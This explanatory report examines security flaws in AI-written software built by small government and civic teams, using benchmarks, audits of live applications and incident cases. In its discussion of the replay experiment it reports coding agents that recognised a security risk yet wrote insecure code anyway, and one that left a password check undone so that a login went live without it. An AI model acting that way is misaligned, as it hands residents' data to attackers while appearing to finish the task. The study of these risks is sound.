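# Security risks of AI-written code in under-resourced public infrastructure

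## What small public teams build with AI, and the security terms involved

AI-written code is code that a language model produces from a request in ordinary language. Since about 2025, the tools have been good enough for people with no programming training to make working software, and some of those people work in town halls, election offices, nonprofits and volunteer groups that track legislation. They make pages, forms and databases through which residents deal with their government, so their software becomes a modest part of public infrastructure. Much of it is useful, but it can contain flaws that let a stranger read or change the records behind it, and tests of generated code often find such flaws. Large organizations employ people to look for them before launch. A *small public team*, meaning one to a few people without a security specialist who run software for a public body or civic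 group, usually has nobody to do that.

### From a request to a running program

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term *vibe coding* in 2025 for having an AI tool write software from plain-language instructions while reading little or none of the code. *A New Era of App Development*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a user who prompts repeatedly and leaves the tool set to accept every change, usually with no formal review. Many people also use the term loosely for any programming with AI help, but whether somebody reads the code matters a great deal for security.

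A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps by itself. With early chatbots, the user had to copy the code into files and get it running. Ohri and De', in *How vibe coding can transform AI adoption in public sector workflows*, name Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the tools that have sped up the spread of vibe coding. Suppose a town clerk asks an agent for a page where residents can book a picnic shelter. The agent creates the files, installs the packages it needs, starts the program, reads the error messages, edits the code and tries again until the page loads. If the clerk has connected a hosting account, the agent can also put the page on the public internet.

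Each of those steps used to require a skill, such as knowing a programming language or configuring a server, and most clerks and analysts couldn't publish software because they lacked those skills. As an unplanned side effect, people who did publish software had usually spent some years among colleagues who would warn them about problems such as a password left in the code. An agent lets the clerk publish without those years. CQUniversity's *‘Vibe coding’ is fun and easy, but there’s a major catch* gives the example of a personal budgeting app that does exactly what its maker asked but may still store the financial data where others can easily get at it. Professional developers routinely check for this, and most beginners don't think to. Similarly, the clerk can see on the screen that the shelter page takes bookings, but not whether a stranger can download the whole list of them.

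### What public bodies and volunteers have built

The village of Burr Ridge, Illinois, runs more than 15 community events a year, from farmers markets to holiday parades, and used to track them in shared Excel files, email chains and sticky notes. *Vibe-Coding Civic Infrastructure* (Hashim, 2026) describes replacing these with a program called Eventide. Hashim, the village's management analyst, vibe-coded it in about 72 hours over a long weekend, using Google's Firebase Studio. Hashim says commercial vendors charge $50,000 or more for similar software. Eventide follows each budget item from "potential" to "paid", tracks vendors and splits sponsorship money between the village and its event coordinators.

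The program also uses AI while it runs. It sends pairs of events to one of Google's Gemini models to check for conflicts. In one case, the model flagged that a sound-equipment vendor had to get from a farmers market to a concert 25 minutes away, and the village moved the concert by half an hour. The vendor had two hours to make the move. Eventide's instructions to the model allow 30 minutes for packing up and 30 for setting up, for a total of 85 minutes with the drive. The warning therefore looks like a false alarm, and apparently nobody checked the times. It did no harm, but it shows how easily people can accept plausible output without checking it.

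The village was already using the version described in HackerNoon's *Vibe Coding Civic Infrastructure* for real events, although it kept its data in the program's working memory. That arrangement is meant for prototypes, since a restart normally wipes the records. Prototypes often come into real use gradually like this, with no clear point at which someone would ask for a review. Hashim's profile also lists "software engineer", so the case is better evidence of how fast one employee can now work than of what an untrained clerk would produce.

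BetaNYC, a civic technology group in New York City, released four tools in May 2026 that connect AI assistants to city records. Each is an MCP server, a small program that lets an assistant such as Claude or Copilot fetch data from a source. One holds all 22,050 sections of the city's charter, administrative code and rules; the others retrieve City Council legislation, the city's official gazette and its spending data. "We vibe-coded MCPs because we knew where the data and endpoints existed," the group wrote in *New Amsterdam's Open Government History* (2026). BetaNYC's *AI Tools*, a page that now lists seven such programs, explains that the group built them with AI coding assistants and that its staff reviewed and tested the code before release. Because of that review, the work doesn't meet the strict definition of vibe coding. The tools also draw on public records, so a leak from one of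 them would expose little about residents.

Volunteers at Chi Hack Night, a civic technology meetup in Chicago, make a broader set of tools for legislative and ballot information. Their *Govbot* offers legislative data from 56 jurisdictions (every state, Congress, the District of Columbia and the territories) as files that anyone can download. Websites that run on it list public hearings, and one of them, Know Your Ballot, shows every race, candidate, judge and ballot question for a given address. Know Your Ballot covered Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin in the November 2026 midterms. Govbot's documentation describes AI models that tag and summarize bills, and chatbots that help developers draft the tagging rules, which people then review and edit. Its makers do not state there that AI wrote the program itself, and the home page carries the label "Built by humans". Govbot is therefore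 included here as an example of what a few volunteers can run for voters across several states, and should not be counted as AI-written code.

Vibe coding is also reaching people outside the civic technology community. Francis, writing for a U.S. Chamber of Commerce program that trains nonprofit executives, recommends it and suggests a first project, a calendar that gathers events from a dozen local organizations' websites. A school technology office wrote to the advice column of TCEA, an education technology association in Texas, about a simple app that a well-meaning staff member had built. The app met a real need, but the office worried about data security, the precedent, and what happens when its maker "walks out the door".

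### How many public employees use AI, and who is there to check

Surveys of government employees mostly measure AI use in general. In the United States, 43 percent of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 17 percent in the second quarter of 2023. That includes the 21 percent of all employees who used it daily or several times a week. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports these figures from Gallup without a sample size. In a Hoover Institution survey of more than a thousand civil servants, one in four used generative AI for work tasks. The Local Government Association surveyed English councils for its *State of the sector* (2025) between December 2024 and February 2025. The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain* reports that the share using no AI had fallen from 19 to 11 percent in a year.

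Small places appear less often in this research, although they are the norm. Pennsylvania has 2,555 municipalities, and nearly 90 percent of them have fewer than 10,000 residents. In *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff of Pennsylvania townships and boroughs with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly. More than a quarter used free personal accounts for work tasks, and most had no policy on generative AI. The sample is tiny and self-selected, as Silva and her colleagues acknowledge, but few other researchers have surveyed governments of this size.

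These employees mainly used AI for writing, summarizing and meeting notes. In November 2026, Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* reported that the manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people, had also used ChatGPT for writing, in this case laws and policies. State technology offices did list code generation among their uses of AI in a 2025 survey by their national association. Route Fifty's *Generative AI’s state government use ticks up* puts generative AI use among those offices' employees at 82 percent, up from 53 percent a year earlier. But state technology offices have developers on staff, which a borough of 8,000 people generally lacks. None of these figures shows how many towns run AI-written software.

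The survey that comes closest to the question is by Ohri and De' of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, who questioned around 200 government personnel in five countries over six months. Only 15 percent, or about 30 people, had heard of vibe coding, and 95 percent of those worked in information technology management. Once the researchers had explained the idea, 64 percent were willing to try it, and 75 percent said they would experiment if they got training. But 92 percent voiced concerns about risks and long-term viability and wanted detailed audit procedures. Ohri and De' don't name the countries or say how they chose respondents, so the percentages are rough.

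It is harder to establish who would do the auditing. *Are local governments prepared for AI?* (American City & County, November 2024) reports that 38 percent of more than 200 local government IT executives called their government "not prepared at all" to use AI safely. All of those governments had an IT executive, so small towns are probably less prepared. Half of the Pennsylvania respondents named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible adoption, ahead of budget at 38 percent. MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed 2,000 state and local employees in January 2025. Its senior researcher told ICMA, the association of city and county managers, for its *AI in Local Government* that about 60 percent had received no AI training from their employer. In the same survey, 28 percent said that people rarely or never reviewed the AI's results. None of these surveys counts security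 specialists or gives separate figures for nonprofits, so there is much less data on staffing than on enthusiasm for AI.

### An invented town and the security vocabulary

Aldermere is an invented town of 20,000 residents. It employs one IT generalist, who looks after the laptops, phones and website, and one analyst, who recently started using coding agents. They are building a polling-place lookup page, where residents enter an address to find out where to vote, and a sign-up form for people who want to comment at council meetings. The lookup page holds only public data, but the form stores names, addresses and phone numbers.

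A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone read, change or disrupt something they should not be able to. It can go unnoticed for years because the software works normally for the people using it, just as town hall staff might use a back door every day without noticing that it doesn't quite latch. In Aldermere's form, a vulnerability might let one resident see another's phone number. The lookup page holds no private data, but a stranger who could change it might send voters to the wrong building.

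Security specialists use *CWE* numbers for types of flaw and *CVE* numbers for published flaws in particular products. With cars, "brake lines that rust through" would be a CWE, and the recall notice for one model with that fault would be a CVE. A flaw in Aldermere's own form is unlikely ever to get a CVE, since nobody else runs the form, so Aldermere can't rely on a published notice to learn about it.

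*Access control* is the set of rules that establish who a user is (*authentication*) and what that user may do (*authorization*). A bank teller authenticates a customer by asking for identification, and enforces authorization by refusing to show that customer a neighbor's account. Software can do the first correctly and still fail at the second. If Aldermere's form asked people to log in but then showed every logged-in resident the full list of speakers, authentication would work, but the lack of proper authorization would expose the speakers' phone numbers.

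A *secret* is a password, key or token that a program uses to reach another system. Some of BetaNYC's tools need one, a free key that the data's owner issues. A *dependency* is a package of other people's code that a program relies on. If that package contains flawed or malicious code, so does the program, however sound the rest of its code is. BetaNYC publishes its tools on npm, a public registry of such packages, so anyone who builds on them takes on BetaNYC's code as a dependency.

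*Static analysis* is automatic scanning of source code for known flaw patterns, without running it. It resembles a spell checker, which can catch a misspelled name but not a letter addressed to the wrong person. Researchers who test AI models often report a *security pass rate*, the share of test tasks on which the generated code shows none of the flaws tested for. If the code for 60 of 100 tasks shows none of those flaws, the pass rate is 60 percent, but the code that passed may still have flaws the test didn't cover.

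Finally, a *risk tier* is a class of systems grouped by how much harm a failure would do, and it determines how much checking those systems require. Building departments already use this approach when they require less inspection for a garden shed than for a school. Official guidance on AI also matches oversight to risk. Aldermere's two projects would belong in different tiers, even though the same two people are building them with the same tools.

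### What a security review involves, and why small teams skip it

The *AI Coding Governance Framework* (2026), one city's internal rules, illustrates a full review. It applies to "citizen developers", its term for employees outside the IT department who build applications with AI or other tools that need little coding. The employee involves IT at the planning stage and later hands over a complete list of dependencies. IT staff read all the code before launch and scan the finished site for exposed files, unsafe scripts and missing protective settings. The process also includes penetration testing, in which authorized testers try to break in. Coding agents get no direct access to secrets by default. IT regularly checks who can view, change or deploy the code, and only IT administrators may put a program into service. An update can trigger any of these checks again. The city bars sensitive data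 from such projects.

Nearly all of these checks fall to an IT department that did not build the program, and Aldermere has no such department. Its IT generalist helped build the form, has never done a penetration test, and would have to fit reading the code around jobs like fixing printers and phones. The town could pay an outside firm, but small governments often build their own software because they cannot afford a vendor, and a review would bring back part of that cost. Few small governments have any AI policy, so usually no rule requires a review.

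A review is also easy to put off when the program works, and AI-written programs tend to look finished early. Aldermere's analyst could start a sign-up form on Friday and show the council a working version on Monday. The council members would try it, see their names appear on the speakers' list, and ask when residents can start using it.

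## How often AI-written code is vulnerable

Aldermere's IT generalist might look up how often AI-written code contains vulnerabilities before telling the council when residents can use the sign-up form. Research published in 2026 gives figures of 3, 44, 79 and 91 percent. These can all be right, because the researchers measured different things.

### How to read a vulnerability rate

The reported rate of vulnerable AI-written code depends on what researchers count. They may count functions (short pieces of a program that each do one job), files, proposed changes or whole applications. Similarly, a health department can report the share of kitchens with at least one violation or the share of individual checks that failed. A kitchen that fails 2 of 60 checks counts as a failing kitchen in the first figure, but only about 3 percent of its checks count as failures in the second.

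The measured rate of vulnerable code also depends on how the code is checked. Static analysis tools are fast and consistent, but they raise false alarms and miss flaws that don't match their patterns. Tests that run the code give stronger evidence, although they catch only the flaws the test writer thought of. Human experts can follow the logic of a whole application, but they are slow and expensive, so they review few of them.

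If AI models fail 44 percent of a set of tasks, nobody can tell whether that is worse than human work until people have done the same tasks and been scored by the same judge.

The best-known early figure for how often AI-written code is vulnerable is about 40 percent. It comes from a 2021 experiment in which Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, then a tool for completing a few lines at a time, fill in code for 89 scenarios built around 18 types of flaw. *Broken by Default* (2026) notes that the experiment relied on matching known flaw patterns to judge the code. The figure is still cited, but it describes a tool several generations old and is not a current estimate.

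### Single functions: Veracode's 2026 test

Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, has tested more than 100 AI models in the same way. According to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models introduced a vulnerability in roughly 44 percent of tasks, compared with about 45 percent the year before. Nearly all of the code was free of syntax errors.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 coding tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. In each task, the model receives an unfinished function with a comment describing what the function should do. There are both secure and insecure ways to complete it, and the prompt gives no security guidance. Veracode's own scanner then checks the model's code.

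All four types of flaw could turn up in Aldermere's form:

- *SQL injection* happens when a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so that the text can alter the command. It could expose or delete the list of speakers. The fix is to send the command and the text to the database separately.
- *Cross-site scripting* happens when a program puts a visitor's text on a page without neutralizing it first, so that the next person's browser may run the text as code. If that person is a clerk who is logged in, the code could act with the clerk's permissions. The fix is to convert special characters so that the browser only displays them.
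- *Log injection* happens when unfiltered text goes into the program's record of events, where it can pass for a genuine entry. The fix is to remove line breaks and other control characters.
- *Weak cryptography* means scrambling data with an outdated method that others can undo. The fix is to use a current one.

The models passed 83 percent of the SQL injection tasks and 87 percent of the cryptography tasks, but only 15 percent of the cross-site scripting tasks and 12 percent of the log injection tasks. Veracode says a model can recognize a risky database command on a single line, but to catch cross-site scripting or log injection it has to follow a visitor's text from where it enters the program to where it comes out. That seems plausible, but the test's design may also contribute. A model that sees one function can't tell whether the surrounding program has already cleaned the text, and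 many web frameworks neutralize text by default.

These two flaws also explain much of the apparent lack of progress. A model with perfect results on SQL injection and cryptography and average results on the other two would score 57 percent overall. Models could therefore improve a good deal on the easier half of the test while their overall scores hardly changed.

Veracode presents its headline figure of 56 percent as the average across all its models, but its averages by type of flaw, model size and specialization all fall between 49 and 53 percent. The figure probably describes only the 11 models in its summer 2026 ranking, whose published scores fit an average of about 56. The evidence is only precise enough to support "about half."

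OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models, at 68 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 followed at 62 percent, according to *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026). Six models scored between 50 and 53 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max was last at 50. The best score fell from the previous year's 72 percent, set by GPT-5 Mini. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 56 percent, compared with 51 percent for the rest. Models built for coding did no better than general ones, and model size made little difference. The programming language mattered much more. Veracode's July 28 press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), gives pass rates of 63 percent for Python and 30 percent for Java.

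The same press release recommends three Veracode products as remedies, so the company has an interest in finding a high failure rate. It also checked the code with its own scanner, and any false alarm counts as a failure by the model. Veracode tested the models on their own, but a small public team is more likely to be using a coding agent, which can read the rest of the project, run the program and revise its work.

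*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), a smaller test whose author doesn't sell a scanner, found similar results. It gave four Claude models 26 Python tasks covering nine types of flaw and checked the first drafts with two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit. Claude Opus 4.8 produced clean code 54 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 47 percent, Sonnet 5 35 percent and Haiku 4.5 31 percent. Sonnet 5 is newer than Sonnet 4.6 but did worse, so a team can't assume that upgrading will make its code safer.

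### Whole features: the SusVibes benchmark

Aldermere's analyst asks an agent for features rather than function completions. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this way of working using SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects.

The researchers based each task on a known vulnerability that a project had fixed and added tests to keep from returning. They took the version from before the fix, deleted the vulnerable feature and some of the code around it, and had an AI system write a request for the missing feature that didn't mention security. Agents then had to write the missing features in projects that averaged 236,000 lines of code. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether it avoided the original vulnerability. The researchers reviewed the security tests by hand so that different but equally safe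 solutions could pass.

SWE-agent, a research framework, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced the most working code of any agent. It delivered a working feature in 57 percent of tasks and a working, secure feature in 11.8 percent of tasks, so 79 percent of its working features were vulnerable. An earlier version of the paper gave 61 and 10.5 percent, and those numbers still appear in places such as Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*

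In one failure, the agent had to write the function that checks a password in Django, a popular web framework. Its version accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, so it passed the functional tests. But it did less work for some accounts, and an outsider could use the difference in response time to work out which usernames exist. Someone trying out the login page wouldn't notice that difference. The secure version does the same amount of work in every case.

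The agents had a general reminder to consider security, which evidently wasn't enough. When the researchers told the same agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid, its secure share rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. When they had it predict the likely flaws itself, the share rose to 14.5 percent, but working features fell from 57 to 50 percent, apparently because the agent broke some features while trying to secure them.

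These models are now old, and newer ones do considerably better. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, runs commercial agents on an extended version of the benchmark. By June 2026, the best secure score in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24 percent, from the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code with Fable 5.1 scored 87.2 percent for working code and 37.4 percent for secure code. Four days later, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported scores of 82.1 percent and 34.1 percent for OpenAI's entry. Claude Code with the older Claude Sonnet 4 had a secure score of 6.1 percent in February. About 57 percent of Fable 5.1's working features still had the flaw.

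The projects and their repairs are public, so a model may have seen the answer in training. Compagna removes solutions that a model seems to have remembered, which lowers some models' scores substantially. Claude Opus 5 falls from 46.4 percent to 32.4 percent, and Fable 5.1 from 41.3 percent to 37.4 percent. Another AI model judges what counts as remembered, so differences of a few points between agents mean little.

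Agents' results on this benchmark improved several-fold while Veracode's average stayed flat. This is probably partly because Veracode tests bare models rather than agents, and partly because its average includes weaker models from many companies and half of its tasks involve the two flaws that models handle worst. The claim that AI code security has stalled is therefore too broad. The best agents have improved, but they started very low and still fail most of these tasks.

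The tasks are also unusually hard. Each is based on a mistake an experienced programmer made in a project far larger than anything Aldermere will build, so a 63 percent failure rate on them shouldn't be taken as the rate for ordinary code.

### Applications already online

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied software that was already running rather than code generated in laboratory tests. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a service that builds whole applications from descriptions, and kept projects in which AI had written at least 90 percent of the code and made at least 90 percent of the recorded changes. That left 9,041 applications, almost all of them for the web. They then picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications that had a working public address.

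Four AI auditing setups examined each application and filed 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates or mistakes. Merging and automated checking reduced these to 1,287 candidates. Two authors then reviewed every candidate and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable in practice. To check for missed vulnerabilities, two outside researchers audited 20 of the projects without seeing the results, and found nothing new.

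Of the 200 applications, 182 (91 percent) had at least one vulnerability, and the typical vulnerable application had six. About two-thirds of the flaws were rated high or critical. Access control failures were the most common, affecting 64 percent of applications. Injection flaws, which include SQL injection and cross-site scripting, affected 54 percent, and failures to verify a user's identity affected 51.5 percent. One application, a platform for a healthcare provider, exposed a large volume of customer information.

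Small applications can be vulnerable too. The 15 smallest in the sample, with up to 5,000 lines of code each, averaged about two vulnerabilities, and the 24 largest averaged 12. The small ones had more vulnerabilities per line of code.

"Hidden security rules" accounted for 55.5 percent of the flaws. These are requirements that nobody stated and the agent didn't supply, such as checking permissions on the server. A user who doesn't know that such a rule exists won't ask for it, and the application looks finished without it. Other flaws came from work that an agent put off. In one application, the agent left itself a note to check passwords once the database had somewhere to store them, and the login page went live without the check.

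Deng and colleagues then replayed 70 of these cases. They restored each project to the moment before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature, and looked for the same flaw. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in eight setups and repeated each run three times.

| What changed in the setup | Runs that brought the flaw back |
|---|---|
| Nothing (short request, mid-level model) | 25.7% |
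| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Changing a few words in the request made more difference than using a stronger model. The detailed technical request produced the worst results, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgment. A conscientious beginner who copies technical wording from the internet could therefore end up with less secure code. In about a fifth of the runs that reintroduced a flaw, the agent had recognized the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway, often with a warning.

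The replay checked only for the original flaw, so a run that avoided it may have introduced another. The audit also doesn't represent public-sector software, because it covers open-source projects from two tools, and an open-source hobby project may get less care than a town's website. But the audited applications were live and mostly AI-written, so the audit is the closest available evidence of what Aldermere's form might contain if nobody reviews it.

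### Files, proposed changes and published flaws

Other researchers have searched much larger collections of code with simpler tools. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) collected 7,703 files from public GitHub projects in which a comment credited an AI tool, which was ChatGPT in 91 percent of cases. The scanner CodeQL could process 7,696 of the files and reported findings in 46.4 percent of them, but a finding can concern code quality alone. The better figure to quote is the 12.1 percent of files that, by Surikov's summary, contained at least one flaw with a CWE number. This figure describes code from people who credited the tool, mostly from the period when they copied code out of a chat window, and may not hold for code written by agents.

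A *pull request* is a proposed change to a shared project, which its maintainers can accept or refuse. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with those of human programmers, drawing the human baseline from projects that received both. Among the 8,933 pull requests that the study could analyze, 2.9 percent of the agents' contained at least one suspicious pattern, compared with 4.6 percent of the human ones. Much of the gap arose because people more often wrote passwords and keys directly into the code. The agents' rates ranged from 1.6 percent for Cursor to 9.5 percent for Claude Code. However, only 241 of the analyzed pull requests came from Claude Code, and its contributions were several times longer than the others, which gives more chances for a suspicious pattern to appear.

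Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns linked to eight types of flaw. Such a search can find a password in the code but not a missing permission check, because there is no text to match. The data end in July 2025 and come from popular projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Contributors to such projects usually know how to direct an agent.

Georgia Tech researchers read public vulnerability notices, find the change that introduced each flaw, and look for the signature of an AI tool. Their *Bad Vibes* reports 74 confirmed cases, 14 of them critical and 25 high. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, the project's public page, has since listed 78 cases from 46,831 notices, with coverage up to March 24, 2026. The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound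 the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.2 percent, which understates the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI, because only 24 percent of the notices came with a fix to trace and many programmers remove the signatures. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, says in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count is a lower bound and the true number is probably five to ten times higher. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security notices and appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

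The rise in the monthly count is ambiguous too, because AI code could be getting worse, people could be writing much more of it, or more tools could be signing the code they write. AI signatures have also become more common in fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) identifies 448 security notices whose fixes carry direct evidence of an AI tool, nearly all from 2026. The number of signatures mostly reflects how much people use the tools. A flaw in a town's own form almost never gets a CVE, so neither count would include Aldermere's.

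### Why the figures disagree

| Source | What it counted | Judge | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Single functions | Its own scanner | 44% flawed | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Features in large projects | Tests that run the code | 79% of the leading agent's working features flawed | The original human versions all had the flaw |
| Compagna | Similar tasks, newer agent | Tests that run the code | 57% of working features flawed | As above |
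| Deng and colleagues | Live applications | AI auditors, then two people | 91% with at least one flaw | None |
| Schreiber and Tippe | Files crediting an AI tool | CodeQL scanner | 12% with a CWE-type flaw | None |
| Kraishan | Pull requests | Text patterns for eight flaw types | 2.9% with a suspicious pattern | 4.6% for people |

The amount of code assessed as one unit explains a good part of the range. If an application has 100 places where a security flaw could occur, and each has a 2.4 percent chance of containing one, the chance that the application has at least one flaw is about 91 percent. Code of the same quality can therefore have a low rate per change and a very high rate per application.

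Laboratory figures are higher partly because the tests select tasks where security flaws are more likely. Veracode chose functions that can be written insecurely, and SusVibes uses features that someone had already implemented insecurely. Ordinary pull requests include many changes to wording, layout and tests, which can hardly introduce a security flaw. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) shows the effect of selection within pull requests. The scanner Semgrep raised at least one new alert in 104 of 675 AI pull requests that dealt with security (15.4 percent), about five times Kraishan's rate for agents. Semgrep also checked for a wider range of patterns, so selection probably accounts for only part of the difference.

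Methods for finding vulnerabilities differ most on access control. The most common failure in the audit of live applications was a missing or incomplete permission check, which people who could see the whole application were able to confirm. Veracode doesn't test for this failure, and Kraishan's patterns can't detect it. Low vulnerability rates from simple scanners are therefore weak evidence that a form holding residents' phone numbers is safe.

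### Whether AI code is worse than human code

Most of the research above can't show whether AI writes less secure code than people do, though vendors and journalists often imply that it does. Veracode tested no human programmers, and the audit of live applications had no human-written group for comparison. SusVibes uses only tasks chosen because the original human-written code was vulnerable, so the original programmers would score zero. Comparing that score with Fable 5.1's 37.4 percent would unfairly favor the AI.

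In their audit, Deng and colleagues found access control failures in 64 percent of vibe-coded applications. Alongside that result, they report a figure of 3.74 percent from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a standard list of web security risks, but they warn against comparing the two directly. The OWASP figure comes from different software and different detection methods, so the gap does not show that AI applications are 17 times worse.

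Direct comparisons of code written with and without AI have had mixed results. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, published in 2023, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) adds that they were more likely to believe their code was secure. Another experiment from the same period, by Sandoval and colleagues, partly conflicted with these results. Both experiments used assistants that are now obsolete. Kraishan's pull requests are newer, and the agents did slightly better in them, but nobody assigned the work at random, so programmers may have given agents the simple, well-defined jobs and kept the risky ones.

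A fair test would give the same specifications to agents and programmers, then have the same auditors review all the code without telling them who wrote what. None of the studies here did that with current agents. Whether AI code is generally less or more secure than human code remains unproven.

The overconfidence in Perry's experiment may matter more to a small team than the difference in code. A colleague normally reviews a professional's first draft, and a scanner and a tester may check it before anyone uses it, but the analyst's draft goes to the council on Monday without those checks. Aldermere's realistic alternatives are a vendor's product or a paper sign-up sheet, since it would never have hired a professional programmer for the form. No researcher has compared AI-written code with either alternative.

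### What a pass rate means for ten functions

Suppose ten functions in Aldermere's form could have a security flaw, such as those that log staff in, save a resident's details or display the speakers' list. If each has the same chance *p* of being clean, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are clean is *p*¹⁰.

| Pass rate per function | Chance that all ten are clean | Flawed functions to expect |
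|---|---|---|
| 56% (Veracode's average) | 0.3% | 4.4 |
| 68% (Veracode's best model) | 2.1% | 3.2 |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 60% | 0.5 |

Even with a 95 percent pass rate for each function, well above any score in Veracode's test, the form would have at least one flaw about 40 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance that all ten functions are clean, the team would need a pass rate of about 99 percent on each. Choosing the best model reduces the number of flaws to repair but has little effect on the chance of having at least one.

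The assumption that functions succeed or fail independently is too simple. An agent that omits a permission check on one page may well omit it on the next. In the replay experiment, half of the 70 flaws recurred under at least three of the eight setups, so some mistakes are systematic. But identical runs gave different results in 22 percent of cases, so mistakes are also partly random. When mistakes cluster, more programs have none, which raises the chance of a completely clean form. If all ten functions always passed or failed together, that chance would be 56 percent. The real figure is somewhere between 0.3 and 56 percent, but nobody has measured it.

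The chance of a clean result also depends on what the functions do. If all ten risked only SQL injection, Veracode's 83 percent pass rate would give a 16 percent chance that all ten pass. If four of them instead displayed residents' text on a page, where the pass rate is 15 percent, the chance would drop to about 1 in 6,000. It should be much higher with a framework that neutralizes text by default, provided the agent doesn't bypass that protection.

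These rates also apply only to functions that could be written insecurely, not to changes like a button's color, because the testers chose only tasks with a possible insecure solution. The polling-place lookup page might have just two such functions, one that searches for an address and one that displays the result. If each had a 56 percent chance of being secure, both would be secure 31 percent of the time.

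## Deciding which public systems to build with AI

Aldermere's form will probably contain at least one flaw, so the town has to consider how a flaw could harm its residents. A bug in a picnic-shelter calendar might spoil a family's afternoon, while a similar bug in a voter list could reveal someone's current address to a violent former partner. A small public team can do little about how often its AI model makes mistakes, but it can limit the harm by choosing what to ask the model to build.

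### What counts as a failure of AI-written code

News reports often mention AI and a data leak together without establishing that AI wrote the faulty code, so it helps to sort incidents by how strong the evidence is that AI-written code caused them. AI-written code is *shown* to be the cause if an investigator, the operator or the code's recorded history establishes that an AI tool wrote the faulty part and that the fault led to the incident. It is *suspected* if somebody points to specific but unconfirmed evidence, such as an AI tool's signature in the code. In all other cases it is *not shown* to be the cause, though it may still have been.

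A leak at Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, meets the standard for "shown". *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) reports that an employee had an AI tool write a program to send marketing emails in batches of 1,000, and every customer in a batch could see the others' addresses. Singapore's data protection regulator traced the exposure of more than 95,000 addresses to the generated code and to the employee's prompt, which hadn't asked the tool to hide recipients' addresses. The employee had tested the program by checking its activity logs but hadn't looked at the test email.

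As of early December 2026, no regulator, auditor or public body appears to have published a comparable finding about a government system. News coverage of the public-sector incidents below doesn't mention AI-written code even as a suspected cause. There is more evidence from the private sector. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes vibe-coded applications that expose corporate and personal data.

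The lack of confirmed public cases is only weak evidence that AI-written code is safe in town halls. Few towns have run such code for long, and a small team may never notice a leak. When people do report a leak, they usually describe what it exposed without saying how the software was written.

### Election systems: voting machines and the pages around them

Voting machines, ballot scanners and vote-counting software normally need certification, which means that election authorities approve a specific version after testing. Small public teams don't build this equipment and shouldn't try. But elections also use a lot of ordinary software, such as polling-place lookups, candidate lists, unofficial results pages, sign-up forms for poll workers and campaign tools for contacting voters. Most of it needs no certification, and a volunteer with a coding agent can build it in a weekend.

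A failure in an election information page can stop somebody from voting, though it can't change a vote that officials have already counted. A voter who goes to a wrong address and reaches the right building after the polls close usually can't vote in that election. A false results page could make people distrust a correct count. Tools that hold voter lists can also reveal where people live, including people with good reasons to hide it.

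The largest documented failure among these tools happened in Alberta, Canada. *Elections Alberta says ‘spoof’ website’s voter info is all fake* (Drinkwater, 2026) reports that the provincial election agency is investigating a separatist group, the Centurion Project, for publishing an app that made the names and addresses of 2.9 million registered voters publicly accessible. AI-written code has not been shown to be the cause, and there may have been no coding flaw at all, since the group may have built the app to display the list.

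*Lawsuit filed over voter privacy breach affecting almost three million Albertans* (Farrell, 2026) describes a proposed class action that accuses the Alberta government, the election agency and the Republican Party of Alberta of failing to protect voter data. No court has tested the allegations. By July, someone had put up a fake election-agency website with invented voter details, apparently to exploit public worry about the leak.

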